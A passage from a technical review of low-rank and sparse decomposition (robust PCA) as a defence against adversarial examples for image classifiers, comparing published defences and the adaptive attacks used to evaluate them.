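None of this limits the rank of a perturbation within one image. A random pattern shared by every image gives a stacked matrix of rank 1, but the pattern itself has full rank. Conversely, if 224 images each receive a perturbation confined to a different row of pixels, each perturbation has rank 1, but the stacked matrix has rank 224.

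The theoretical argument by Liu and colleagues has the same limitation. They consider the matrix of gradients of a network's class scores with respect to the pixels. This matrix has one row per class, so its rank is at most the number of classes, C. The shortest perturbation that changes a locally linear network's answer is a multiple of the difference between two rows, so it lies in a space of at most C dimensions. Each step along the gradient of the loss also lies in such a space.

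But each row is a flattened image, which can have any rank when returned to its original shape. For example, in a two-class linear classifier with random weights, the shortest perturbations for all images lie along a single line, so the space has one dimension, but that direction has full rank when reshaped into an image. For ImageNet, the argument's limit is 1,000 dimensions, while a 224 by 224 matrix can't have a rank above 224 anyway. PGD with an l-infinity budget also replaces each gradient with its signs, which can take the step outside the space.

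The energy measurements and the truncation tests are therefore the relevant evidence for a defence that splits each image separately, while the theorem and the universal perturbations would matter for one that stacks many images in one matrix.

### What classifiers read from low-rank images

Even if PCP puts the whole perturbation in L, discarding L also removes part of the image. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* shows how much classifiers depend on the components of an image with the largest singular values. Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar took 1,000 ImageNet images, kept only the k largest singular values of each colour channel, and measured accuracy for every possible k.

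An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy rose sharply as the rank of the images increased from 50 to 100, then levelled off. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was less accurate on complete images, but its accuracy rose at much lower ranks, where it was more than 20 percentage points ahead of the ordinary network. There was a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network's accuracy levelled off around rank 15. Networks that resist attacks therefore rely more on the strong, low-rank content of an image, and a defence that discards the low-rank part would remove much of this content.

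They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on modified images and tested them on complete ones:

| Training images | Accuracy on complete test images |
|---|---|
| Complete | 95.21% |
| Top 20 singular values only | 95.41% |
| Top 5 only | 91.54% |
| Top 2 removed | 31.71% |
| Top 3 removed | 28.02% |
| Top 5 removed | 13.54% |
| Top 10 removed | 11.19% |

The last four rows probably understate how much information remains after discarding the low-rank part, although the results look very bad given that guessing would give 10%. These networks trained on remainders but were tested on complete images, whereas a sparse-only defence would process training and test images the same way. The remainder of a truncated SVD also differs from S. PCP can keep a strong, isolated edge intact in S, while truncation spreads part of it into the layers it removes, as happened to the bright corner of the four-pixel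 image.

Low-rank content does not guarantee robustness. A 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, aimed at a chosen wrong answer, succeeded on 99.27% of images even against the CIFAR-10 network trained at rank 5. On ImageNet, training at rank 30 reduced the attack's success from 95.87% to 73.19%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 78.35% to 69.07%.

*A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* compares only networks that could learn from the strong layers. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a test in which both the training and the test images contained only selected principal components of the whole CIFAR-10 collection. Using only the last components, along which the images hardly vary, a standard network reached about 39% accuracy, well above chance. The signal in these components was too faint for robust classification.

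An attacker can overwrite a signal if it is faint. If two classes differ along some direction by less than twice the l2 budget, the attacker can move an image of either class to the midpoint between them. Discarding the strongest layers can therefore leave enough information to classify clean images but too little to classify attacked ones. How far this applies to PCP depends on how much of the class information in S is in strong edges rather than faint detail.

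The sparse part, S, influences ordinary classifiers. *LSDAT* (Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues, 2021) splits ImageNet photographs by minimising the same combination of nuclear norm and l1 norm as PCP. Its attack leaves the low-rank part unchanged and gradually blends the sparse part with that of a photograph from another class. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, the attack changed a ResNet-50's answer on 70% of the images, after an average of 31 queries.

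This result supports part of the case for sparse-only input, because it suggests that S contains information about the class. But it also shows that an attacker can change a classifier's answer without touching the original L. (PCP would not necessarily return the same L for the attacked image, so a sparse-only classifier might receive something other than the blend.)

### Low frequency and low rank

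Studies of spatial frequency also suggest that robust networks rely on broad, smooth structure. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) made hybrid images by combining the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different class. They then moved the boundary between the two ranges to find where a network was equally likely to choose either class. A lower boundary means the network needs fewer low frequencies to recognise an object.

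The boundary was at 0.528 of the highest frequency the image can hold for an ordinary network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and at 0.371 for a network trained to represent images somewhat as a mouse's visual cortex does. The second network was also harder to fool, with the smallest successful perturbation averaging 3.09/255 per pixel, compared with 1.34/255 for the ordinary network.

Li and colleagues found the same preference for low frequencies in seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Blurring the images before training and testing also improved robustness, even against attacks that could compute gradients through the blur.

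If L holds most of an image's smooth content, these results are evidence against discarding it. The evidence is weaker for larger photographs, because Li and colleagues found that the simple division into low and high frequencies explained robustness less well on ImageNet. They suggest that some robust features there may not be entirely low-frequency.

Perturbations also differ between networks. Li and colleagues found that attacks on robust CIFAR-10 networks contained more low frequencies than attacks on ordinary ones. Savostianova and colleagues found that PGD perturbations had a smaller nuclear norm when the network was adversarially trained. Putting such perturbations in L could increase PCP's objective less, which would help a defence that keeps only the sparse part. But these networks also depend most on the strong, smooth content that this defence removes.

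Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, with a marked difference between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on images from ImageNet. They call the idea that perturbations are always high-frequency a common misconception.

Frequency and rank are also different properties. The earlier checkerboard has the highest possible frequency but a rank of 1, and a single diagonal wave has a rank of at most 2 at any frequency, because

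cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

where a depends only on the row and b only on the column. Each product is one column pattern multiplied by one row pattern.

If a filter keeps only a k by k block of an image's frequencies and sets the rest to zero, the filtered image has a rank of at most k, as the appendix to *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* explains. A Gaussian blur only weakens high frequencies, so in exact arithmetic it leaves the rank unchanged, although many singular values become very small.

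Rank and frequency often go together in practice. In the face perturbations that Cho and colleagues measured, high frequencies made up 31% of the energy in the top 50 layers and 93% in the rest. But they point out that rank and frequency have no fixed relationship in general. How PCP splits an image also depends on more than these two properties. The 14 by 14 and 15 by 15 squares from the earlier examples have the same rank and almost the same frequencies, but PCP puts one in S and the other in L.

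### The missing measurement

None of these studies reports where PCP puts an adversarial perturbation in a photograph. To find out, researchers would need to split each image twice. Let L and S be the two parts of the clean image, and L′ and S′ the two parts after an attack adds the perturbation δ. Because each pair adds up exactly to its image,

(L′ − L) + (S′ − S) = δ

The l2 norms of the two differences would show how much each part changes, but they are not shares of a whole, because the two changes can partly cancel. In the earlier image with rows (7, 2) and (2, 1), lowering one pixel by 0.1 is a perturbation with an energy of 0.01, while the resulting changes in L and S have energies of about 0.21 and 0.20. Reporting that half the change was in L would hide that both parts changed far more than the image did.

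A perturbation can have a lot of energy but little effect on the classifier, so the effect has to be tested separately. One way is to add only L′ − L to the clean image and check whether an ordinary network still misclassifies it, then repeat with S′ − S. This would show which of the two changes causes errors in a network that takes the whole image as input.

Testing a sparse-only defence also requires training a network on sparse parts and comparing its outputs for S and S′. A low-rank-only defence requires the same comparison for L and L′, using a network trained on low-rank parts. Random perturbations of the same size would serve as a control, and repeating the tests at several values of λ would show whether any benefit depends on careful tuning.

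Researchers would also need to repeat the measurements with perturbations computed against the whole defended system. These perturbations may differ in rank, and in how they split between L and S, from those computed against an ordinary network.

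## Tested defences and which part they keep

The published defences closest to sparse-only input all give the classifier the low-rank part of an image, or a low-rank reconstruction of the image, and discard the rest. They are still informative because the discarded part is roughly what a sparse-only classifier would receive.

Most of these papers test defences against black-box attacks that use a substitute network, or against attacks by someone who knows the classifier but not the preprocessing (called grey-box attacks in some of the papers).

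### PCP with a smoothness penalty

The closest relative of PCP is LRTGV, a method that Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Low-rank matrix recovery with total generalized variation for defending adversarial examples*. It sets a random share of the pixels to zero, splits the damaged image M by solving

minimise (weighted nuclear norm of L) + λ · (weighted l1 norm of S) + TGV(L), subject to L + S = M

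and gives L to the classifier. The weight λ has its standard value.

The weighted nuclear norm divides each singular value by a preliminary estimate of its size plus a small constant. If the constant is 0.01, singular values of 10 and 0.1 contribute about 1.00 and 0.91, instead of 10 and 0.1 as in the ordinary nuclear norm. The weighted sum is therefore close to the rank, and a faint pattern adds nearly as much to it as a strong one. The weights on S similarly bring the l1 norm closer to a count of non-zero pixels. The deleted pixels are exempt, so L can take any value there without a penalty on S.

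TGV stands for total generalised variation, a measure of roughness. The simpler total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row that brightens steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, and so does a row with one sudden jump from 0 to 1. Penalising total variation therefore gives no reason to prefer the slope, and restored images tend to break up into flat steps. The generalised version also fits a slope p at each pixel:

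TGV(L) = minimum over p of α₁ · (l1 norm of ∇L − p) + α₀ · (l1 norm of the rate of change of p)

For the steady row, p can equal the true slope everywhere, so both terms are zero away from the borders. The jump still adds to the penalty.

Li and colleagues tested LRTGV on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. They prepared ten masks for each image, each keeping between 60% and 80% of the pixels, but used a single mask that kept 70% for each test image. This suggests that they trained the network on reconstructed images, although they don't say so outright. All the attacks were black-box. They included PGD and a momentum attack, which accumulates gradients over its steps so that the perturbation transfers better to other networks.

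They also put simpler low-rank methods in the place of LRTGV, including PCP itself. In each case the classifier received the low-rank part. These are the accuracies with a budget of 8/255:

| Method | Clean | PGD | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.06% | 34.18% | 24.36% |
| PCP | 79.08% | 53.52% | 39.17% |
| PCP with a weighted l1 norm | 79.32% | 55.36% | 44.65% |
| PCP with both norms weighted | 80.55% | 60.64% | 51.47% |
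| LRTGV | 83.85% | 71.45% | 67.17% |

The last two rows differ only in LRTGV's smoothness term, TGV, so comparing them isolates its effect. TGV accounts for 10.8 of the 17.9 percentage points by which LRTGV beats PCP under PGD, and 15.7 of the 28.0 points under the momentum attack. More than half of the improvement over PCP comes from penalising roughness, which has no direct connection with rank.

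The advantage also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, LRTGV raised accuracy under PGD from 30.18% to 58.89% and kept 95.99% accuracy on clean images. An earlier method, LCHP, did about as well, and was slightly ahead under the momentum attack, with 60.56% against 60.17%. LCHP uses the network's gradients to find the pixels that most affect the answer, rebuilds those by low-rank completion, and smooths the rest. When the attack budget doubled to 16/255, LRTGV's accuracy under PGD fell to 31.35%.

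A separate experiment by Li and colleagues gives an idea of how much of an image L loses. They turned a random 20% of the pixels in fifteen greyscale pictures black or white, the kind of corruption PCP was designed for, and compared the recovered L with the original. PCP's average score was 25.19 decibels, a typical error of about 14 brightness levels per pixel. LRTGV's was 29.42 decibels, or about 9 levels. Both errors are larger than the 8 levels by which an attacker can usually change a pixel. Some of the error may be leftover noise, but at least part of it is probably image detail that went into S.

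### Splitting small regions

*Local RPCA defense* applies robust PCA to local regions of the image rather than to the whole image. It keeps the low-rank part, uses wavelet denoising to remove what remains of the perturbation, and passes the reconstructed image to a pre-trained classifier without retraining it. Its tests used the Carlini–Wagner attack and the Square attack, a black-box method that tries random changes to square regions. The project's summary describes the defence as effective but gives no accuracies and does not specify whether either attack took the preprocessing into account.

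Applying PCP to small blocks instead of the whole image changes which objects a classifier receives, even without an attack. If the blocks are 8 by 8 pixels and λ is standard, the earlier rule for uniform rectangles on black puts the switch from S to L at an area of 8 pixels, compared with 224 pixels for a whole 224 by 224 image. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels inside one block would therefore go to L, whereas in the whole image it would go to S. Small blocks let a low-rank-only classifier keep finer detail but would remove that detail from a sparse-only classifier's input, so anyone adapting this method to sparse-only input would have to reconsider the block size or λ.

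### Restoring detail after a low-rank step

Discarding everything outside the low-rank part blurs or removes detail that a classifier may need. *Image Defense Algorithm Against Adversarial Attacks Based on Low-Rank Dimensionality Reduction* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) adds a second step to restore some of that detail.

The first step is non-negative matrix factorisation. For each colour channel, it searches for two matrices, W and H, with no negative entries, whose product minimises the squared error from the channel. W has 40 columns and H has 40 rows, so the product has rank at most 40. This step keeps the product and discards the remainder.

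This low-rank image differs from the L that PCP would find. At rank 1, the method reduces the earlier four-pixel image to the first layer of its singular value decomposition, which spreads the corner's brightness into the other pixels. A strong, isolated detail can therefore distort the low-rank image instead of disappearing from it.

The second step rebuilds the low-rank image from patterns that the defender learned in advance from 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs:

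1. Separate the low-rank image into three layers of detail, from fine to coarse.
2. Cut each layer into small patches.
3. Approximate each patch as a weighted sum of a few patterns from that layer's dictionary.
4. Put the patches and layers back together, and give the result to the classifier.

In the finest layer, a patch is 14 by 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 numbers. The dictionary has 1,000 patterns, but each patch can use at most six. Six patterns can describe an ordinary edge or texture reasonably well, but they should have difficulty reproducing a perturbation that looks unlike clean photographs. If the low-rank step has smeared an edge, the closest combination of patterns will often contain a sharper edge.

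The second step estimates the missing detail from the low-rank image alone, so it can't recover the actual detail that the first step removed. This keeps out whatever part of the perturbation was in the remainder, but it can also produce the wrong texture. The method is called sparse reconstruction because it builds each patch from a few patterns. "Sparse" doesn't refer to S here, and the final image isn't mostly zeros.

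Zhang and Yu used three attacks (FGSM, an iterative version of it, and DeepFool) at four perturbation sizes. For each of the twelve combinations, they collected 1,000 attacked ImageNet photographs that a VGG16 network misclassified. In the grey-box test, the defence had to restore the correct answers of the same VGG16. In the black-box test, the defended classifier was a ResNet-50. They didn't retrain either network. These are the averages over all twelve sets:

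| Processing | Black-box, ResNet-50 | Grey-box, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank step only | 33.7% | 27.4% |
| Low-rank step and sparse reconstruction | 39.0% | 32.6% |
| Total variation minimisation | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| JPEG compression | 23.8% | 18.0% |

Sparse reconstruction improved results in every set, by 1.4 to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that a classifier trained on ordinary photographs does worse on low-rank images because they lack detail. The comparison with other defences is weaker evidence, because Zhang and Yu chose the rank and dictionary settings for the best defensive performance but ran the rival methods with the settings from their original papers. The lead of 2.5 to 2.7 points over total variation minimisation could partly be due to this difference in tuning.

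VGG16 started at 0% because the test contained only successful attacks, so the grey-box column shows the share of wrong answers that processing corrected, not robust accuracy over all images. ResNet-50 may have classified some of the same images correctly without any defence, and without that baseline we can't tell how much of the 39.0% is due to the processing. There is also no figure for accuracy on clean images after processing.

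### Completion and compression

Three earlier defences keep the global structure of an image without using a sparse part. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes some of the pixels, then looks for the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that approximately matches the remaining pixels. PCP has to identify the pixels that don't fit the low-rank pattern, whereas ME-Net randomly selects which pixels to replace.

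*Structure-Preserving Progressive Low-rank Image Completion for Defending Adversarial Attacks* describes SPLIC, which holds a random half of the pixels fixed and re-estimates the other half. It then swaps the halves, so that it eventually replaces every pixel. Instead of the nuclear norm, SPLIC uses

smoothed rank = (number of singular values) − Σ exp(−σ² / 2δ²)

together with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. A singular value σ of 3δ adds about 0.99 to the smoothed rank, and one of 0.3δ adds about 0.04. The algorithm starts with a large δ, which makes the problem easier to solve, and reduces it until the formula approaches the true rank. For CIFAR-10 it also limits the rank to 8 out of a possible 32. Accuracy rose as the limit fell from 32 to 8, then dropped again as the loss of image content outweighed the removal of noise.

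*TensorShield* compresses several photographs together. Its best version stacks five colour images in a four-dimensional array and approximates the array with a tensor-train decomposition, a chain of smaller arrays. The decomposition limits the five images to 90 shared patterns along one of their dimensions. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs then classifies the approximated images without retraining.

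| Defence | Images and budget | Classifier retrained | Clean accuracy | PGD without access to the defended system | Attack that includes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Yes | 94.9% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| SPLIC | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Yes | 94.0% | 92.2% | 68.5% |
| TensorShield | ImageNet, 4/255 | No | Not reported | 51.5% | Not tested |

The undefended networks scored 7.6% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on ImageNet under PGD. The last column uses BPDA, an attack that runs the real preprocessing but replaces it with a simpler function when computing gradients. ME-Net faced 1,000 steps of it and SPLIC only seven, so the table doesn't show that SPLIC is the stronger defence. (*Structure-Preserving Progressive Low-rank Image Completion for Defending Adversarial Attacks* lists ME-Net at 59.8% in its own comparison.)

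The gap between the last two columns is the main result. With the same perturbation budget, ME-Net's accuracy was about 92% against attackers who didn't know about the defence and 41% against attackers who did. Combining ME-Net with adversarial training raised accuracy against informed attackers to 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. The combination also had higher accuracy on clean images, at 85.5% compared with 79.4% for adversarial training alone.

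Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks for ME-Net. One starts from a reconstructed version of the image, and the other confines the perturbation to the image's strongest singular vectors. The adversarially trained network scored 62.5% and 74.7% against them, compared with 52.8% under ordinary BPDA, so the specialised attacks were weaker and add little evidence of robustness. Later attacks on ME-Net were more effective ("Attacks that take the decomposition into account").

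Compressing several images together added little to TensorShield's accuracy. Processing each photograph alone with a rank of 40 gave 49.8% accuracy under PGD, less than two points below the best five-image version. Shield's method, JPEG compression at random qualities, gave 44.6%. Under FGSM, TensorShield scored 43.6% and Shield 29.4%. In all these tests, however, the attacker ignored the preprocessing.

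Retraining seems to matter more than the choice of low-rank method. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of completing the matrix: minimising the nuclear norm, a faster approximation of it called Soft-Impute, and discarding the small singular values. After retraining, the accuracies under a 40-step black-box PGD attack were 91.0%, 91.3% and 89.4%. The SPLIC paper tested ME-Net and the same two alternatives on a CIFAR-10 network that had not been retrained, and reported 31.3%, 27.3% and 12.1% under a grey-box PGD attack. The second attack used knowledge of the classifier, so the whole difference can't be attributed to retraining. But the spread between the methods was also smaller with retraining, at 2 percentage points rather than 19, so a network trained on imperfect reconstructions apparently doesn't need the best one.

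### PCP steps inside a transformer

Teo and Nguyen apply PCP to a network's internal features instead of its input image. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its attention layers then update each list with a weighted average over all the patches, giving more weight to similar ones. To compare patches, an attention layer uses a key matrix K with one row per patch. Each row has 64 numbers in the small transformer used in their main experiments.

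RPC-Attention treats K as the sum of a low-rank L and a sparse S. On each pass, it shrinks the entries of K − L plus a correction to get S, then applies an attention step, instead of singular value shrinkage, to get L. After a few passes, the layer discards S and passes on L, so this is a low-rank-only design. L and S are made of features, so neither can be viewed as a picture. L describes what the patches have in common, and S contains isolated feature values that don't fit.

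Teo and Nguyen trained the networks on ImageNet with the new layer in place. They tried up to six passes in the first layer, or two passes in every layer:

| Test | Ordinary attention | Six passes, first layer | Two passes, every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 70.44% | 71.49% | 70.59% |
| FGSM | 23.38% | 27.22% | 29.20% |
| PGD | 4.98% | 5.20% | 6.12% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.44% | 50.36% | 48.77% |
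| AutoAttack | 23.09% | 24.74% | 23.51% |

The attacks had access to the whole network, including the new layers, which makes this a harder test than most in this section. The FGSM and PGD rows are for the largest budget tried, so they can't be compared with the others. The improvements are consistent but small. With six passes, accuracy rose by 1.7 points under AutoAttack and by 1.1 points on clean images, so a slightly better classifier may account for much of the gain. The larger gain under FGSM nearly vanished under PGD, the stronger of the two attacks.

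Separating out S may also account for little of the gain. The best values of λ were 3 and 4, while the standard rule gives at most 1/8 for a matrix with rows of 64 numbers. Exact PCP leaves S empty for any λ above 1, as it does with images.

RPC-Attention stops long before it could reach the exact solution, but its formulas suggest that S is also nearly empty when it stops. The shrinkage threshold is 4λ times the average size of the entries in K. In the two-pass version, where λ is 3, an entry of S can be non-zero after the first pass only if the corresponding entry of K is more than twelve times the average. An entry that is still zero can become non-zero on the second pass only if K and L differ there by more than six times the average.

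The printed update for L also subtracts the correction, whereas the correct PCP formula adds it. When S is zero, the second pass then applies attention to the output of the first, so the benefit could come from the extra attention steps. Comparison with a network that repeats the attention step without computing S would help test this.

### Low rank combined with diffusion

A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise from images, so a defender can use one to clean attacked images. The defender adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, and the model then removes both. Too much noise also erases the object. *LoRID*, by Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), replaces one long round of this process with many short ones, which reduces the error according to their analysis. It can also begin with a low-rank step.

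For the low-rank step, LoRID folds the image into a multidimensional array and applies a Tucker decomposition, which extends the singular value decomposition to such arrays by keeping a limited number of patterns along each dimension. LoRID passes this approximation to the diffusion model and discards the remainder. The experiments used standard WideResNet classifiers, and the method doesn't require retraining them.

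LoRID's headline results used diffusion alone, without the Tucker step, so low rank contributed nothing to them. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and an attacker who knew the purification process and could compute gradients through it, LoRID scored 59.14% under AutoAttack, while an earlier diffusion defence scored 46.88%. (An overview table in the LoRID paper has 54.14%, but the improvement quoted in the text matches 59.14%.) On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and approximate gradients, LoRID scored 56.54% and the earlier defence 44.39%.

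Zollicoffer and colleagues compared versions with and without the Tucker step only under black-box attacks. These are the accuracies on attacked CIFAR-10 images:

| Budget | Diffusion only | Tucker step, then diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 88.39% | 88.12% |
| 16/255 | 85.86% | 86.23% |
| 32/255 | 69.87% | 78.04% |

The low-rank Tucker step made almost no difference at the usual budget and added about eight points at four times that budget. It also lowered clean accuracy by up to 1.1 points. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the step completely, because the versions with it used three fewer rounds of diffusion (at 8/255, for example, two instead of five). The step may have partly made up for the missing rounds.

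The theory behind LoRID suggests why the benefit depends on the budget. Its bound on the remaining error improves when

(image detail lost by the Tucker step) + (size of the perturbation that survives it) < (size of the original perturbation)

with all three measured by the l2 norm. For a CIFAR-10 colour image, the right side is at most 1.74 with a budget of 8/255 and 6.96 with a budget of 32/255. The lost detail stays the same whatever the attacker does, so it can easily outweigh the benefit for a small perturbation and become worthwhile for a large one. The inequality compares upper bounds, not actual errors, but the measurements follow the same pattern.

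A sparse-only defence faces a similar trade-off. It has to gain more from removing the perturbation than it loses by discarding the useful image content in L, and the perturbation is small at the budgets researchers normally test.

### What the results imply for sparse-only input

No known published study trains one classifier on L and another on S, then attacks both. The results above therefore give only indirect evidence about sparse-only input, by showing what happens when S or a similar remainder is missing.

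In the PCP experiment by Li and colleagues, black-box PGD lowered accuracy by 52.9 percentage points without a defence and by 25.6 points when the classifier received only the low-rank part, L. About half of the accuracy loss remained after the sparse part, S, was removed. Under the momentum attack, almost two-thirds remained.

If the rest of the damage had been in S, a classifier that received only S would still be exposed to a substantial part of the attack. This would fit the earlier arithmetic, in which PCP divides a perturbation with random signs between the two parts. But the experiment also deleted 30% of the pixels before the split, and the classifier may have been trained on reconstructed images. Either the deletion or the training could have reduced the damage without PCP. Separating these effects would require one version of the experiment that deletes pixels without PCP and another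 that uses PCP without deleting pixels.

A perturbation can change both L and S at once, as in the four-pixel examples, so the damage that remained with L is not evidence that S is safe, either. Subtracting the damage found in L from the total would not give the damage in S.

High clean accuracy on low-rank images shows that they contain plenty of information about the class, at least for pictures as small as those in CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show that S contains little. The same information can be in both parts, for instance when L holds the broad shape of an aeroplane and S holds its outline. The gain from restoring detail in Zhang and Yu's experiments suggests that fine structure also helps a classifier, although the restored detail came from a dictionary and not from S.

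Steunou and colleagues cite earlier work in which using ordinary PCA to remove the directions of least variation forced attackers to use larger perturbations. Like the wavelet front end from Marzi and colleagues, that defence keeps much of the broad structure that using only the sparse part would discard.

Nearly all the attacks here aimed to fool a classifier that receives a whole image or a low-rank reconstruction, so we can't use the reported accuracies to predict how often an attacker who targets the sparse component S would succeed.

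## Attacks that take the decomposition into account

An attacker who knows that a classifier receives only the sparse part S will look for a change to the image that makes PCP return a misleading S. Nobody appears to have published such an attack. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on other defences, several of which keep the low-rank part L, and from attacks that use low-rank or sparse structure.

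### Why an unaware attacker is a weak test

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers of most of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found stronger ones for all thirteen.

One of these defences, Mixup Inference, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's answers. The underlying network had a robust accuracy of 42.5% on CIFAR-10. Blending raised this to 63.4% against an attacker who ignored it, and to about 57% against the designers' adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of PGD, accuracy fell to 43.9%, so nearly all of the apparent gain had depended on the attacker not fully accounting for the blending.

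Another defence is closer to PCP because it repeats a thresholding step. It keeps only the strongest frequency components of an image and trains the classifier on the result. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels, but they had computed the perturbations for the classifier alone. When an attack targeted the whole system, changing a median of 14.8 pixels was enough to fool it, about the same as for an undefended network.

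Attacks computed on a substitute network are also a weak test. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below roughly 50%. This limits what we can conclude from the earlier figure of 53.52% for PCP with L kept, which came from a black-box attack.

Removing most of a perturbation may not be enough either. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, erased random portions of FGSM perturbations and left the photographs intact, which no real defence can do. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to eight brightness levels, a ResNet-152 classified 11% of the attacked ImageNet photographs correctly. Erasing half of the perturbation made almost no difference, and erasing 80% raised accuracy only to 17%, compared with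 79% on clean images.

The earlier linear classifier suggests why. An attacker could shift its score by about 79 on a 224 by 224 image, and a random fifth of that perturbation would still shift it by about 16. So if PCP put four-fifths of a perturbation in L, the remainder in S could still do serious damage. But PCP doesn't choose pixels at random, and a network trained on sparse parts might react differently.

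### Computing gradients through the solver

PCP has no simple formula, but an evaluator can differentiate the steps of its algorithm. Shrinking an entry has slope 1 if the entry's magnitude exceeds the threshold and slope 0 if it is below the threshold. Singular value shrinkage also has a derivative, except where a singular value exactly equals the threshold. Standard formulas for differentiating an SVD divide by differences between singular values, so nearly equal values can cause numerical trouble. Automatic differentiation software can then backpropagate through every iteration. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the frequency defence this way.

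Differentiating through hundreds of passes takes a lot of memory, so the evaluator may prefer to differentiate the solution itself. To do this, the evaluator holds the rank of L and the set of non-zero pixels in S fixed, then calculates how L and S change with the image.

The earlier image with rows (7, 2) and (2, 1), whose sparse part is a 3 in the top-left corner, shows what such a calculation can reveal. For small changes, L keeps rank 1 and S stays confined to that corner, so

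corner of S = top-left pixel − (top-right pixel × bottom-left pixel) / (bottom-right pixel)

The slopes for the four pixels, in the order of the formula, are 1, −2, −2 and 4. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 and wants to dim the corner of S would lower the top-left and bottom-right pixels and raise the other two. The rows of the image become (6.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 0.9), and the corner of S falls from 3 to 6.9 − 4.9 = 2, a drop ten times as large as the change allowed in any pixel.

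BPDA replaces a function's derivative with that of a simpler function, such as the identity. The identity often works for denoising, where the output resembles the input. S doesn't usually resemble the image, and using the identity for it assumes that L stays fixed when the image changes. In the example, the attacker would calculate a slope of 1 for the top-left pixel and 0 for the others, and would lower the top-left entry of S only to 2.9. An evaluation of sparse-only input that used the identity could therefore greatly overstate its robustness. The identity is easier to justify for low-rank-only input when L is close to the original image.

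Attackers can also work without derivatives, using only the classifier's outputs. They make small changes to the image, observe how the scores or labels change, and estimate which direction to move the image in. PCP makes each query slower, but it always gives the same output for the same image, so these attacks are easier than against a randomised defence.

### How shrinkage can hide gradients

With a shrinkage threshold of 1, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0. Raising the entry by 0.3 still gives 0, so the slope is zero and provides no direction for a gradient attack to change the entry. Raising it by 0.7 gives 0.2, so an attacker whose budget allows that change can still use the entry to affect the output.

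Rounding causes a similar problem. If a defender saves S as an 8-bit image before classification, the slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Tramèr and colleagues describe a network whose outputs are rounded very finely. Ordinary gradients are useless against it, but an attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues also broke k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that hides gradients on purpose. In each layer of a network, it keeps only a fixed share of the values, the largest tenth in the version they tested, and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values survive, so the loss jumps and its gradient is valid only over a minute distance. The designers reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly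 shifted copies of the image at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0% and 0.16% respectively.

Shrinkage in PCP is gentler, because an entry that crosses the threshold grows smoothly from zero. The exact solution can still jump when the same content fits equally well in L or S, as with the 4 by 4 square. Averaging over nearby images would be sensible in any attack on PCP, whether the classifier receives L or S.

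### The re-evaluation of ME-Net

ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and gives the classifier a low-rank reconstruction, seemed more resistant to adaptive attacks than earlier defences when Yang and colleagues published it in 2019. Under BPDA, it kept 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an earlier defence based on total variation kept only 0.4%. Two attacks that Yang and colleagues designed specifically for ME-Net left it with 41.5% and 64.9% accuracy, and two that used only the classifier's outputs left it with 87.4% and 93.0%.

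These output-only results are weaker evidence than they seem, because both attacks do badly against any randomised defence. If a small change to the image alters the classifier's output, the attacker can't tell whether the change or a new random mask caused it.

BPDA had a related problem because each gradient came from a single mask, so it partly reflected a weakness that the next mask would remove. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* suggested combining BPDA with averaging over the randomness, which had already defeated other preprocessing defences.

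Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2020. They used code and models from Yang and colleagues for the version of ME-Net that discards small singular values, and trained the nuclear norm version themselves. At every step of PGD, they averaged the gradients from 40 masks:

| Version of ME-Net | Accuracy before averaging | Accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Small singular values discarded | 35% | 15% |
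| Small singular values discarded, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Nuclear norm minimised | 40.8%, from Yang and colleagues | 13% |

The result in the middle row is the most damaging. Adversarial training alone gives the same ResNet-18 network more than 40% robust accuracy, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used during training was too weak, so the network never learned to resist the worst perturbations. The same could happen to a sparse-only classifier if its adversarial training used poor gradients through PCP.

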